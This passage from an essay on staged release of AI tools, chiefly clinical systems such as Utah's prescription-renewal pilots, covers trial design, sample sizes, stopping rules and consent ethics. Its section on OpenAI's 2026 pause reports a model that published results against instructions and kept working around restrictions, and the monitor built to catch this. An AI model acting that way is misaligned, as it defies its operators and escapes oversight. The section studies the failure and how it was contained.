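Weak monitoring also makes an uneventful trial less informative. If s is 50% and the trial detects no harm, the probability of harm falls from 35% to 21%, and the planner can reasonably continue. If s is only 30%, it falls to 27%, which is above the 25% limit that applies when there is nothing more to learn from the tool. The planner should then withdraw the tool even though the trial detected no harm. Few hospitals would do this, which is a good reason to check before release whether a trial that detects no harm would be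 enough to justify keeping the tool.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat short-run effects as an imperfect guide to long-run effects, so some uncertainty remains after any trial. They conclude that if enough uncertainty remains, the developer may be right to withdraw a tool even if the trial suggested that its effects were fairly small.

A trial can also make a harmless tool look harmful, because a few bad outcomes in the first month may be due to chance or to patients who were sicker than usual. If the hospital then withdraws the tool, it loses the later benefit, just as it would if all the users had left. In the 35% example, release stops being worthwhile if a harmless tool has more than about a 32% chance of being withdrawn by mistake.

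These problems compound. If 20% of users leave and there is a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless tool, the expected later benefit falls to 64% of its original value, below the 68% needed to justify release. Either problem alone would leave it at 80%, which the planner could tolerate.

### Harm to people who did not choose the tool

Gans's planner counts everyone's gains and losses, but developers have less reason to, because the people the decisions are about cannot stop using a tool that someone else has chosen.

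Suppose a developer receives the full benefit of a tool but bears only half the damage, through lawsuits and a worse reputation. From the developer's point of view, d is 2 instead of 4. It will release the tool if the probability of harm is below 66%, although the limit for society is 39%. If it bears only a quarter of the damage, it gains from release however likely harm is. (This assumes that the developer, too, can withdraw a harmful tool after one period.)

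Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a new technology too quickly when they don't bear all of the harm it does to society. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first, because the uses that are most dangerous for society are not necessarily the ones that cost companies the most. Regulators who cannot tax sectors differently can still help by banning the technology where it could do the most damage until the risk has fallen.

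Guerreiro and colleagues show that making developers pay for all the damage they cause solves the problem only if developers and regulators agree about the risks. A developer that underestimates the probability of harm also underestimates what it will have to pay. Suppose the true probability is 45%, but the developer believes it is 30%. The developer would release the tool even if it had to pay for all the damage, because its estimate is below the 39% limit.

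They propose that a regulator decide whether a tool needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide on wider release. The regulator could do this without knowing what the developer really believed, but it would need a sound estimate of its own, which may be difficult to make without the developer's data.

Who gets a tool first sometimes matters more than how many people get it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models releasing AI systems that could help both attackers and the people defending against them. A public release gives both sides the new system at once. An early release to defenders gives them time to prepare while attackers still have the previous version, and it remained the best choice across the range of costs in the paper's sensitivity analysis. This argument is harder to apply to a sepsis alert, which has no attackers, but the paper describes another case in which neither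 full release nor waiting is best.

### Competitors and better models

Competition can make waiting bad for a developer even when it is good for society. Suppose the probability of harm is 35%, and testing would expose 80% of harms. Waiting is worth 0.396, more than twice as much as immediate release. But if a rival would take more than about 53% of the developer's later users during the wait, releasing now is better for the developer. Society loses much less than the developer when a rival takes those users, because they still have a tool, although the rival's may be no safer.

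*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants' choices also depended on what the opponent had done before, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain the results. The race was highly simplified, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in real companies.

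Competition can increase the chance that someone discovers a product's harms. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models companies that must divide their resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. In a winner-takes-all contest, each company devotes fewer resources to investigation than a monopolist would, but more companies are investigating. For example, if a monopolist had a 40% chance of discovering a harm and three competitors each had an independent 20% chance, there would be a 49% chance that at least one competitor discovered it.

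Figueroa and colleagues find that total investigation is more likely to rise when luck largely determines which company wins, because each company then risks less by diverting resources to investigation. Their model assumes that every discovery becomes public, but a hospital benefits from a competitor's discovery only if the competitor discloses it and the same failure affects the hospital's own tool. Failures that depend on local records or working habits may not occur elsewhere.

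Developers and hospitals may also wait because a better model is coming. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares a company's options of installing a system now, running a pilot, or waiting. Suppose a system installed today could use only 30% of later improvements without an expensive rebuild. An advance worth $100,000 to a hospital that waits would then be worth about $30,000 to one that had already installed the system. Faster progress can therefore make installing now less attractive, even though it makes AI more useful.

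A pilot can be better than either alternative if the organisation learns enough from it to justify its cost. Staff might learn how to prepare data, check the system's output and fit it into their work, which would help them use a later model. Tewari works for an investment firm, and his calculation covers a company's costs and profits, not harm to third parties. But the distinction between learning to use AI and committing to one system is also useful for hospitals.

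The benefit of learning early also depends on how long the lessons last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that safety knowledge loses value at a steady rate as models become more capable. If half of it still applies after one major improvement, only a quarter will apply after two. Learning early protects people through more of development, but learning later may be more productive, because stronger models can help with the research and the results have less time to become outdated. In the paper's main scenario, where research is equally productive throughout and knowledge keeps its full value, learning first is best.

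Some lessons about decision support will probably apply to any model, such as Penda's discovery that advice must arrive before the clinician has explained the treatment to the patient. A list of one model's mistakes, however, may be of little use once a different model replaces it. Developers can often learn the longer-lasting lessons from a small release, or from realistic rehearsals with staff, before the model's advice is as good as they would like.

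## How can a release be limited so that failures do less harm?

Developers who release an imperfect model can still control how many people it affects, which cases it handles, which answers users see and who checks them. These limits reduce harm, but most also hide some of the failures developers hope to find.

### Fewer people or safer cases

Releasing a model to fewer sites or users reduces the number of people a failure can reach. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 1,000. If a hospital group uses the model for all 20,000 of its patients, the fault will harm about 20 of them. A pilot on one ward with 500 patients has only a 39% chance of including anyone the fault harms, so it will probably harm nobody but also fail to reveal the fault. Small pilots are better at revealing problems that affect nearly everyone, such as advice that arrives too late.

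The choice of sites also affects what a pilot can reveal. If a fault occurs only with equipment that one hospital in five uses, a pilot at a single randomly chosen hospital has a 20% chance of exposing it. Spreading the same number of patients across five hospitals raises the chance to 67%, but all five then need training and someone to watch for problems. Hospitals that volunteer are also likely to be better prepared than those that join later, so the pilot may go more smoothly than the wider release.

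Developers can instead restrict the model to cases where a mistake should do little damage. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot of this approach, in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew about 190 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed them. The system may not change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Doctronic also excluded all injectable medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

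However, a list of medicines is only a rough guide to risk. This one includes blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. A medicine that was safe for a patient last year may also no longer suit them. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said he often finds that patients' circumstances have changed after six months (Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026)).

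Success with routine cases is also weak evidence of how a system will handle the cases left out. Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes medicines once its system has proved safe, but the pilot will have produced no examples of them. A developer who adds medicines to the list should therefore treat the addition as a new release.

### Withholding uncertain answers

Developers can also limit harm case by case, by showing the model's answer only when it is likely to be right. Suppose the model shows answers for 700 of 1,000 cases, and 2% of them are wrong (14 errors). It withholds its answers to the other 300, 15% of which would have been wrong (45 errors), so users see 14 errors instead of 59.

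Developers can still learn from the 45 hidden errors if the software records the withheld answers and the outcomes later become known. The 300 cases then work like a silent trial inside a live release. If the software discards the withheld answers, developers see only the cases the model already handles well and will have little data from difficult cases to train the next version.

Somebody still has to decide the 300 cases without help, and may get some wrong. Suppose users follow every answer they see and make mistakes in 12% of cases when working alone. They would then make 36 errors in the withheld cases, for a total of 50. That is 9 fewer errors than the original 59, rather than 45 fewer.

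Withholding fewer answers might work better. Suppose the 300 consist of 100 cases in which the model is wrong 25% of the time and 200 in which it is wrong 10% of the time. Withholding only the first 100 replaces 25 errors by the model with 12 by users, so the total falls to 46. Withholding the other 200 as well replaces 20 errors with 24. Developers should withhold an answer when the user would do better alone, which they can find out only by measuring how well users do alone. (Cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people, in which case withholding helps less.)

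Withholding low-confidence answers depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. It does not prevent confident mistakes, which did the most damage to trust in the betting game. Users may check the remaining answers less carefully if they believe the doubtful ones have been removed. Withholding can also burden some groups more than others, as it did older patients screened for eye disease in India.

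Escalation rules also can't use information the system doesn't have. Patients taking some of the medicines on Utah's list, including one for heart failure, need regular blood tests. In a commentary quoted by Nonalgorithmic, researchers said they found nothing in public documents to show that Doctronic's system can see patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. The system does ask patients whether they have had the tests, but they may not remember or may not know the results.

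In its first five months, Utah's AI prescribing system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious, which means about 87 patients in every 1,000 cases waited for a doctor unnecessarily. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Utah's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

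### A doctor checks every answer

Having a second person review the model's output can stop mistakes before they reach anyone, and each correction gives developers a labelled example. If the first user catches half of the model's mistakes and an independent reviewer catches half of the rest, a quarter get through. The reviewer will probably catch fewer mistakes if both people see the same persuasive answer before forming a view. Review also takes much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so developers usually want to relax it.

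Utah planned to introduce its prescription-renewal tool in three phases. At first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the tool is decision support. Later, the tool issues renewals itself and doctors check them afterwards. A second pilot, run by Legion Health, covers only psychiatric medicines for patients in stable treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce has published numerical conditions for this pilot.

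| Phase | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews every case before the prescription is sent | First 250 patients, no stated pass mark | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement required |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no stated pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement required |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

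Doctronic's contract lists measures such as agreement with doctors but sets no minimum result for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the next phase.

Sources also disagree about the length of Doctronic's first phase. The contract sets it at 250 patients in total, but Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must complete 250 renewals in each of nine classes of medicine, or 2,250. From January to September, it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the public broadcaster KUER. At that pace, 2,250 renewals would take nearly three years, but the contract lasts one year and can be extended only once, by up to a year. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The stricter rule is safer, but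 under it the pilot may never produce evidence about the later phases.

### What does 98% agreement prove?

Legion's first condition allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. A system that actually disagrees with doctors in 3% of cases would have about a 13% chance of passing by luck, and one that disagrees in 2% of cases would have a 44% chance. The second condition is much stricter. It allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, so the 2% system would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

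But the stricter test comes after doctors have stopped checking renewals in advance. The system with a 2% disagreement rate would reach its tenth disagreement after about 500 cases on average, and those renewals would already have gone to the pharmacy. The system could no longer pass at that point, so Legion should return to advance review immediately instead of waiting for the remaining 500 cases.

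Doctronic's results would not have met Legion's first condition. In the first five months, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor then looked at those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. The 97% figure is generous because a mistake lowers it only if both doctors object. If each doctor independently notices 70% of a certain kind of mistake, both will notice only 49% of them.

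But doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. If two doctors agree on only 91% of renewals, a competent doctor would fail a 98% requirement. Utah now expects companies to publish disagreement rates alongside a measured human baseline, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Companies should also give the date of each phase change and the results that justified it.

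Agreement rates count a missing blood test and a dangerous drug interaction equally. Utah's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written after about three months, adds a risk rating, and none of the disagreements reported by then was worse than "minor-to-moderate". By September, however, 13 of the reviewed renewals had raised safety concerns and had both doctors disagree with the system, according to the data Nonalgorithmic cites. If the reviewed renewals were the 600 or so that the system completed, this is about 2%. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but doctors were there to stop such renewals, so this does not show that the system could safely work alone.

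Once review is relaxed, reviewing a percentage of cases may give too small a sample. At the pace of the first nine months, 5% to 10% of Doctronic's renewals would be three to seven cases a month. A fault that affects one renewal in 50 would be absent from a sample of seven about 87% of the time. It would be better to require a minimum number of cases, at least until many more people use the service. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that, in designs like Utah's, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Such designs are meant to do this, but it makes the size of the sample much more important.

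Approval should also apply only to the version that doctors reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals after seeing which referrals were too cautious. The system would then approve cases it used to refer, which its record on approved renewals does not cover. The health law scholar Michelle Mello describes a related risk, "scope creep", in which companies change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again (TechTarget). Even a change that improves average accuracy can cause mistakes where users no longer expect them.

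### Releasing in random order

These limits don't show whether people are better off with the tool. After three months, Utah had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Even with those measures, it will need a comparison group. A critic quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) wanted the pilot suspended and redesigned, and argued that such a programme should generate usable long-term information.

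A developer who releases a tool in steps can, with little extra work, choose the order at random and compare sites that have the tool with sites still waiting for it. Suppose four of 20 clinics receive the tool each month. After the third step, 12 clinics have it and eight are waiting. If errors have fallen from 10% to 8% of cases at the clinics with the tool, and from 10% to 9% at the others, only about one percentage point of the improvement is due to the tool. Without the waiting clinics, the developer would have attributed both points to the tool. The Saudi sepsis trial used this design, with wards instead of clinics.

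Random order protects patients only if the developer checks the results before each step. If four clinics join every month and outcomes take two months to appear, eight more clinics will have the tool before the results from the first four are complete. Waiting longer between steps solves this, but if the tool is useful, the last clinics go without it for longer. The comparison also ends once every clinic has the tool, so it will not measure harms that take years to appear.

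Starting with the best-prepared clinic is safer, but a fair comparison requires releasing the model to clinics in random order. A reasonable compromise is to start with one or two well-prepared clinics, fix the obvious problems, and then randomise the order of the rest.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

A limited release is useful only if the developer is prepared to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported stopping such a release of the long-running model that had published its results against instructions. Only some staff had access, and the company monitored their use.

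Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together led to results that nobody would have approved. Existing safety tests had missed this behavior partly because they used shorter tasks. Controls that judged one action at a time were also poorly suited to detecting it.

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, which had been a weakness. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause the work and alert the user. To check the monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged that everything they missed was of low severity. It then restored limited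 access. OpenAI had deliberately made the safeguards too cautious at first, and it later adjusted them to interrupt less often.

OpenAI concludes that the experience supports iterative deployment, but it is judging its own policy, and it reports neither detection rates nor the length of the pause. The case does show that a small, closely watched release can expose failures early enough to correct them. It also suggests that OpenAI should have tested the model on longer tasks before giving it to staff, which might have revealed some of these failures without any release.

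OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI later disclosed other incidents that it had discovered only months after they happened.

Limiting who could use the model did not keep all its effects inside the company either. OpenAI quickly withdrew what the model had published, but outsiders had already seen it and used it in their own work. The information was harmless in this case, but a tool that a hospital releases to only ten doctors may affect hundreds of patients.

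### What makes a pause credible?

Developers need to decide before release what would make them stop, because afterwards each incident can look like an exception, and the people making the decision may have spent months on the tool. One catastrophic error should be enough to stop the release. For other dangerous recommendations, a hospital might decide to pause the tool if reviewers find three in the first 100 cases. If the true rate is one in 200, this rule has about a 1% chance of pausing the tool. If it is one in 20, the chance is 88%. Checking the count more often doesn't cause extra false alarms, because the rule depends only on whether the total reaches three within those 100 cases.

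Legion's agreement thresholds determine when the company may move to the next phase. They are not stopping rules in this sense, because a system that fails could stay in its current phase while people decide what to do. A complete plan also includes criteria for going back a phase and for ending the pilot.

Someone must have the authority to act on the rule, preferably someone who does not profit from continued use. Under the Doctronic contract, Utah's AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the state's medical licensing board cannot. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and objected that nobody had consulted it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

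The Department of Commerce refused, arguing that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was reasonable at the time, but the argument will no longer apply if the pilot reaches the later phases. The state would then need another reason to continue. Because the contract sets no pass marks, critics and officials could look at the same figures and disagree about whether the system had failed.

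The state also needs information to use its authority, but Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals and the company supplied the monthly reports. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which Nonalgorithmic says relies on ten volunteer clinicians. The state's workload is also growing. The slides for the board mention about 40 proposals for new pilots, and in October Utah announced several more, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

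Interventions that don't stop the whole release can make it easier to act early. In Utah's pilot, pharmacists can see when a prescription renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor, and patients can ask for a human review. The pilot has also removed one medicine from its list without stopping renewals of the others. Developers can turn off the model at a single site or return to an earlier version, if they have kept that version working.

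Finally, people need a way to do the work without the tool. Suppose a clinic's tool handles 1,000 prescription renewals a month, each of which would take a doctor five minutes. Switching it off creates about 83 hours of work a month. If the clinic has already given that time to other duties, managers may keep a faulty tool running because patients would otherwise go without their medicines. The clinic can test whether it can manage without the tool by switching it off for a day while it is working well.

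The same applies to cases the system withholds. Legion's agreement requires urgent ones to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If a business day has eight hours, this could mean three working days, a long time for a patient who has mentioned suicide.

Switching a tool off leaves its earlier decisions in place. If Doctronic's system wrongly renewed a patient's medicine yesterday, the patient may have a 90-day supply at home. The company must log every decision, which should make it possible to find affected patients, but someone still has to contact them. Shorter renewals during the early phases would leave less medicine to recall, but patients would have to request renewals more often.

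## Is it ethical to learn from people who bear the model's errors?

Limiting a release reduces the harm a model can do, but it does not change who bears that harm. A hospital chooses a sepsis alert, its staff decide whether to act on it, and the developer gains data for the next version. The patient makes neither choice but bears the consequences of a wrong alert, often without knowing the alert exists. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) calls this an externality, because the system benefits from experimenting while other people bear the risk. It notes that this can happen even when a model's predictions are unbiased.

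The problem also arises outside medicine. According to Imperial College London, LinkedIn ran thousands of experiments on 20 million workers over five years without their knowledge, and the experiments affected their ability to get a job.

### What delay costs

Waiting can harm people too. Suppose a court's risk tool would identify 50 defendants a month whom judges now detain but could safely release. Each month of delay keeps 50 people in jail unnecessarily. Nobody can name them, so the harm to them is easier to overlook than the harm to someone the tool wrongly classifies.

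This argument requires evidence that the tool improves on present decisions for each group it affects, not just on average. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month and makes errors in 100 cases. A new tool cuts errors from 80 to 48 among the 800 patients in the larger group, but raises them from 20 to 32 among the other 200. Total errors fall from 100 to 80, yet the smaller group is worse off. If the hospital uses the tool only for the larger group, the total falls to 68 and neither group is worse off. It can run the tool silently for the smaller group until it works for them too.

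A developer who justifies the risk of deployment partly by what they will learn must have a real prospect of using the data. If nobody will review the failures, or nobody has the budget to correct them, learning cannot count in favour of release. The developer would then have to justify the tool by its benefit to current patients alone.

Critics can object that the argument for release assumes the tool is better, which the release is supposed to find out. If the developer already knows this, there is less need to learn from patients, and if not, the lives saved are speculative. The best reply is that existing practice is often untested too. In the lecture *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2019) argues that health systems, schools and businesses often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control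 the means of finding out what their policies do. This is a good argument for a release with a comparison group, but a much weaker one for giving an uncertain tool to everyone.

### Research or quality improvement?

Institutions usually treat a project as research if it aims to produce knowledge that others can use, and as quality improvement if it aims to improve their own services. Research normally requires independent ethical review and often each participant's consent, but a hospital can often change its own procedures without either.

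Releasing a model to learn from it may serve both quality improvement and research. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that evaluating a minor change to usual care may count as quality improvement, and that an evaluation may not count as research just because it uses random assignment. A new model that comments on every diagnosis is probably not a minor change.

Penda Health's two studies show how much consent arrangements can differ for almost the same tool. In the first, a quality improvement study, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinical officers. Korom and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics committee, the Ministry of Health and other authorities, but did not ask patients for study-specific consent. They relied on Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and the use of de-identified records for research. The committee accepted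 this because the research used routine data and did not change the care patients would have received during the rollout anyway. The researchers did ask clinicians for written consent to a survey, because Penda did not normally conduct such surveys.

For the randomised trial that followed, Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from patients before the consultation and from the officers. They told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but not which group their officer was in. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI, which had funded the first study, contributed only computing credits and technical advice. Two of the trial's researchers held stock options in Penda.

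The committee's reasoning in the first study was sound if the rollout is taken as given. Penda's decision to introduce the tool exposed patients to the risk, and the research added little further risk. But any organisation could avoid asking for consent by deciding on a rollout first and studying it afterwards.

However, a strict consent rule for studies could make matters worse. If Penda had needed consent to study the tool but not to introduce it, Penda might have given it to every officer at once. More patients would have faced the same risk, and nobody would have learned whether the tool helped. A more sensible rule would base the safeguards on the risk to patients, whether or not the organisation calls the project research.

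### Consent to what?

Letting a developer reuse a medical record mainly puts the patient's privacy at risk, while letting a model advise the patient's doctor can lead to the wrong treatment. A patient may reasonably accept either and refuse the other.

In Penda's first study, patients had agreed to the general form in 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits (78%). Korom and colleagues excluded the other 11,664 visits from their analysis. But the officer's group determined whether AI Consult advised the officer, so refusing the form kept a patient's data from the researchers without keeping the model out of the consultation.

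A silent trial uses patients' data without affecting their care. Kwong and colleagues argue that researchers have an ethical obligation to test a model first in a minimal-risk setting like this. Their kidney software also ran on a local computer and sent nothing over the internet, which reduced the privacy risk.

Patients also cannot withdraw from training as easily. A hospital can immediately stop showing a model's advice about a patient, and Penda's patients could withdraw their data from the first study until 15 days after it ended. But once a developer has trained a model on a record, deleting the record does not remove what the model learned from it. Developers should therefore ask for consent to training separately, since a patient who lets researchers count a model's mistakes has not necessarily agreed to help build a company's next product.

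Refusals can distort what developers learn. Suppose 22% of patients do not share their records, and a tool makes errors for 40% of them and 30% of the patients who do share. Developers would measure an error rate of 30%, but the true rate would be about 32%. This distortion is a reason to explain well why the data is needed, but it does not justify using the data without permission. In the Toronto survey, some of the families who did not support AI in their child's care said they knew too little about it.

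Asking patients to consent to a model's advice may be practical, although hospitals use a lot of software without asking them. When Agweyu and colleagues asked, only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined, though asking required research assistants at every clinic. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment and those who lacked the mental capacity to consent, so a study that depends on consent may reveal least about some of the patients for whom a mistake would be most serious.

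A reasonable compromise is for hospitals to give patients general notice of established tools, but to ask for each patient's consent or offer an easy way to opt out when they use a model partly to learn how it fails. For emergency patients, who cannot be asked in time, an independent committee would have to decide.

### Can a flawed model be tested fairly?

Researchers usually consider it ethical to assign people to treatments at random only if there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. This usually means uncertainty among experts as a group, since an individual doctor will often have a preference.

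A trial could be ethical even when everyone knows the model makes mistakes. Doctors make mistakes too, so there can still be equipoise between doctors working alone and doctors using the model. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors working alone are wrong in 12%. Nobody yet knows how often doctors will be wrong when they see the model's advice. They might catch most of its errors, or accept them and add their own.

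But equipoise may hold for only some patients. If a silent trial shows that the same model is wrong for 25% of patients over 80, while doctors alone are wrong for 12% of them, there is little reason to expect the advice to help that group. The hospital should leave these patients out of the live trial until the developer has improved the model. Similarly, nobody could have justified showing surgeons the first version of the kidney model after it had flagged every scan.

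Evidence that a tool works raises the opposite concern, that withholding it may be unethical. Penda's first study found fewer errors in the records of officers with AI Consult, so critics could object to withholding it from half of the officers in the next trial. But the first study had not shown a clear benefit to patients. The trial set out to test for one by counting treatment failures. Experts could be fairly confident that the tool improved the records and still be uncertain whether it helped patients.

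Hidden warnings make the objection harder to answer. In the first study, the young adult with chest pain died after the software generated several red alerts but did not show them to the officer. Patients in the comparison group received the care they would have had without the tool, and nobody knew whether acting on its alerts would improve outcomes. But researchers can plan for such cases by showing the most urgent warnings to every clinician. The trial could then not measure the benefit of those warnings, which would be a significant loss if the tool's main purpose were to prevent rare disasters.

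### Technology as a social experiment

Some philosophers argue that releasing a new technology is an experiment on society, even if its developers don't call it one. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows its social effects, and by the time they are clear, it may be too entrenched to change. He proposes introducing a new technology gradually and learning from what happens.

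Van de Poel derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics instead of making individual consent the main test. If a chemical plant might explode, asking everyone nearby for consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to the others. The information needed for informed consent may also not exist, because some risks are unknown.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
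| Avoiding harm | 1. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits.<br>2. Someone monitors data and risks while respecting privacy.<br>3. Those in charge can and will change or stop the experiment.<br>4. They contain risks as far as reasonably possible.<br>5. They scale up in a way that avoids large-scale harm and improves learning.<br>6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in.<br>7. The experiment does not undermine resilience. |
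| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits.<br>9. Responsibilities are clear. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The people affected know about the experiment.<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.<br>12. The people affected can influence it.<br>13. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, receive extra protection or benefit in particular.<br>15. The distribution of risks and benefits is fair.<br>16. Harm is reversible or, if not, leads to compensation. |

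The first version of Epic's sepsis alert would have failed the first condition at many hospitals, because they could have discovered its low accuracy from their own records. It would also have done badly on conditions 10 and 13 wherever patients did not know the model was scoring them. Utah's prescription pilot does better on both, because patients can ask for a human review. Condition 11 is harder to judge in Utah, because a state office approved the pilot but the medical licensing board objected that it had not been consulted.

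The conditions were designed for technologies of every kind, and two of them suit decision support less well. Condition 8 requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, because the risks of an experimental technology are often too uncertain to weigh precisely. A hospital with results from a silent trial can usually weigh the likely benefits against the likely harms, and should do so. Condition 11 replaces individual consent with collective approval, but patients, unlike the neighbours of a chemical plant, are usually easy to identify and ask. One patient can also refuse without preventing anyone else from using the tool.

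Van de Poel calls his list a first attempt, and it leaves open what to do when conditions conflict. Excluding vulnerable people may protect them now, for example, but their absence from the data can make the next model less safe for them.

In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) argues that tests outside the laboratory, such as self-driving cars on public roads, often cannot uphold informed consent and the right to withdraw without being severely altered. He concludes that such research needs independent oversight and new ethical rules. Developers could use this argument as an excuse not to ask for consent. A pedestrian cannot easily opt out of a road test, but a hospital can often switch off an alert for one patient, so a hospital that doesn't offer this should have to explain why.

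People's ability to refuse also depends on their circumstances. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of biometric and payment systems tested in refugee camps. Someone who needs aid is hardly free to decline the technology that delivers it.

### When software chooses whom to experiment on

An ethics committee normally approves a study's plan before the study begins. Some software, however, automatically chooses which option to try on each person and changes its choices as results arrive. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles of research ethics to such systems: developers should protect people's autonomy, minimise the risks to them and distribute those risks fairly. The systems raise ethical questions, including one about their resistance to some common safeguards. Bird and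 colleagues consider these questions urgent because the systems may control services that large populations depend on, such as healthcare and transport.

To see why fairness is difficult, suppose a lender has records of 10,000 loans to one group and 100 to another. Its estimate for the smaller group is about ten times less certain. Software that experiments wherever it is most uncertain will therefore direct more experimental loans to the smaller group, even if nobody intended to single that group out. The committee may have approved the total number of experimental loans without knowing who would receive them.

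*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. It also proves that the presence of one group can make results worse for another, and that in some cases no algorithm can avoid this. But if people differ enough, deliberate experiments may be unnecessary. Suppose the better of two treatments depends on age. A system that gives each patient the treatment that looks best for them will use both across a varied population, and can learn about both without giving anyone the one that looks worse. This would not help the lender in the earlier example, which refused everyone in one group and so learned nothing about them.

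If some experimentation is unavoidable, developers have to decide how to divide the burden. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) uses proportional fairness, a principle from bargaining theory that chooses the division with the largest product of the groups' net gains. Suppose learning would prevent 50 errors in group A and 40 in group B, but the necessary experiments would cause 20 errors, which the developer can divide between the groups. If each bears 10, their net gains are 40 and 30, and the product is 1,200. If A bears 15 and B bears 5, both gain 35 and the product rises to 1,225, the highest possible. The group that benefits more from learning therefore bears more of the errors. The rule is attractive, but it treats each group as a single person. The 15 people in group A who suffer the errors may not be among the 50 who benefit from the learning.

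### Who goes first, and who benefits?

The first people exposed to a model often do not receive the improved version. A lender's regular customer may later benefit from the improved model, but a patient whose sepsis the alert misses may never return. The usual defence is that everyone benefits from the risks past patients bore and should accept some risk in turn. This works only if the first people exposed do not always come from the same places or groups.

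Most of Penda's clinics serve low- and middle-income parts of Nairobi, while the model belongs to an American company. The arrangement could be exploitative if Penda's patients bore the early risks and richer hospitals gained most of the benefit. In its favour, Penda's own staff designed the tool for their clinics, and running the model cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, so Penda could realistically keep using it for its patients. Agweyu and colleagues also shared their findings with the Ministry of Health and plan to release de-identified data. None of this would compensate a patient harmed by bad advice, so a developer that gains commercially from early use should arrange compensation before anyone is hurt.

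Releasing the model to vulnerable groups last, in order to protect them, can be unfair. These groups wait longer for any benefit, and the developer may have fixed only the failures that affected earlier users. A silent trial that includes them from the start avoids much of this problem.

Random decisions can also seem unfair because they treat similar people differently. If a lender approves one in 20 of the applicants it would normally refuse, two people with identical records will receive different answers, and the lender cannot give the refused applicant a reason based on merit. But when there is no good reason to prefer one person, a lottery gives both the same chance. Existing decisions also involve a good deal of luck. For example, a patient at a walk-in clinic sees whichever doctor is free, and doctors often prescribe different medicines for the same condition.

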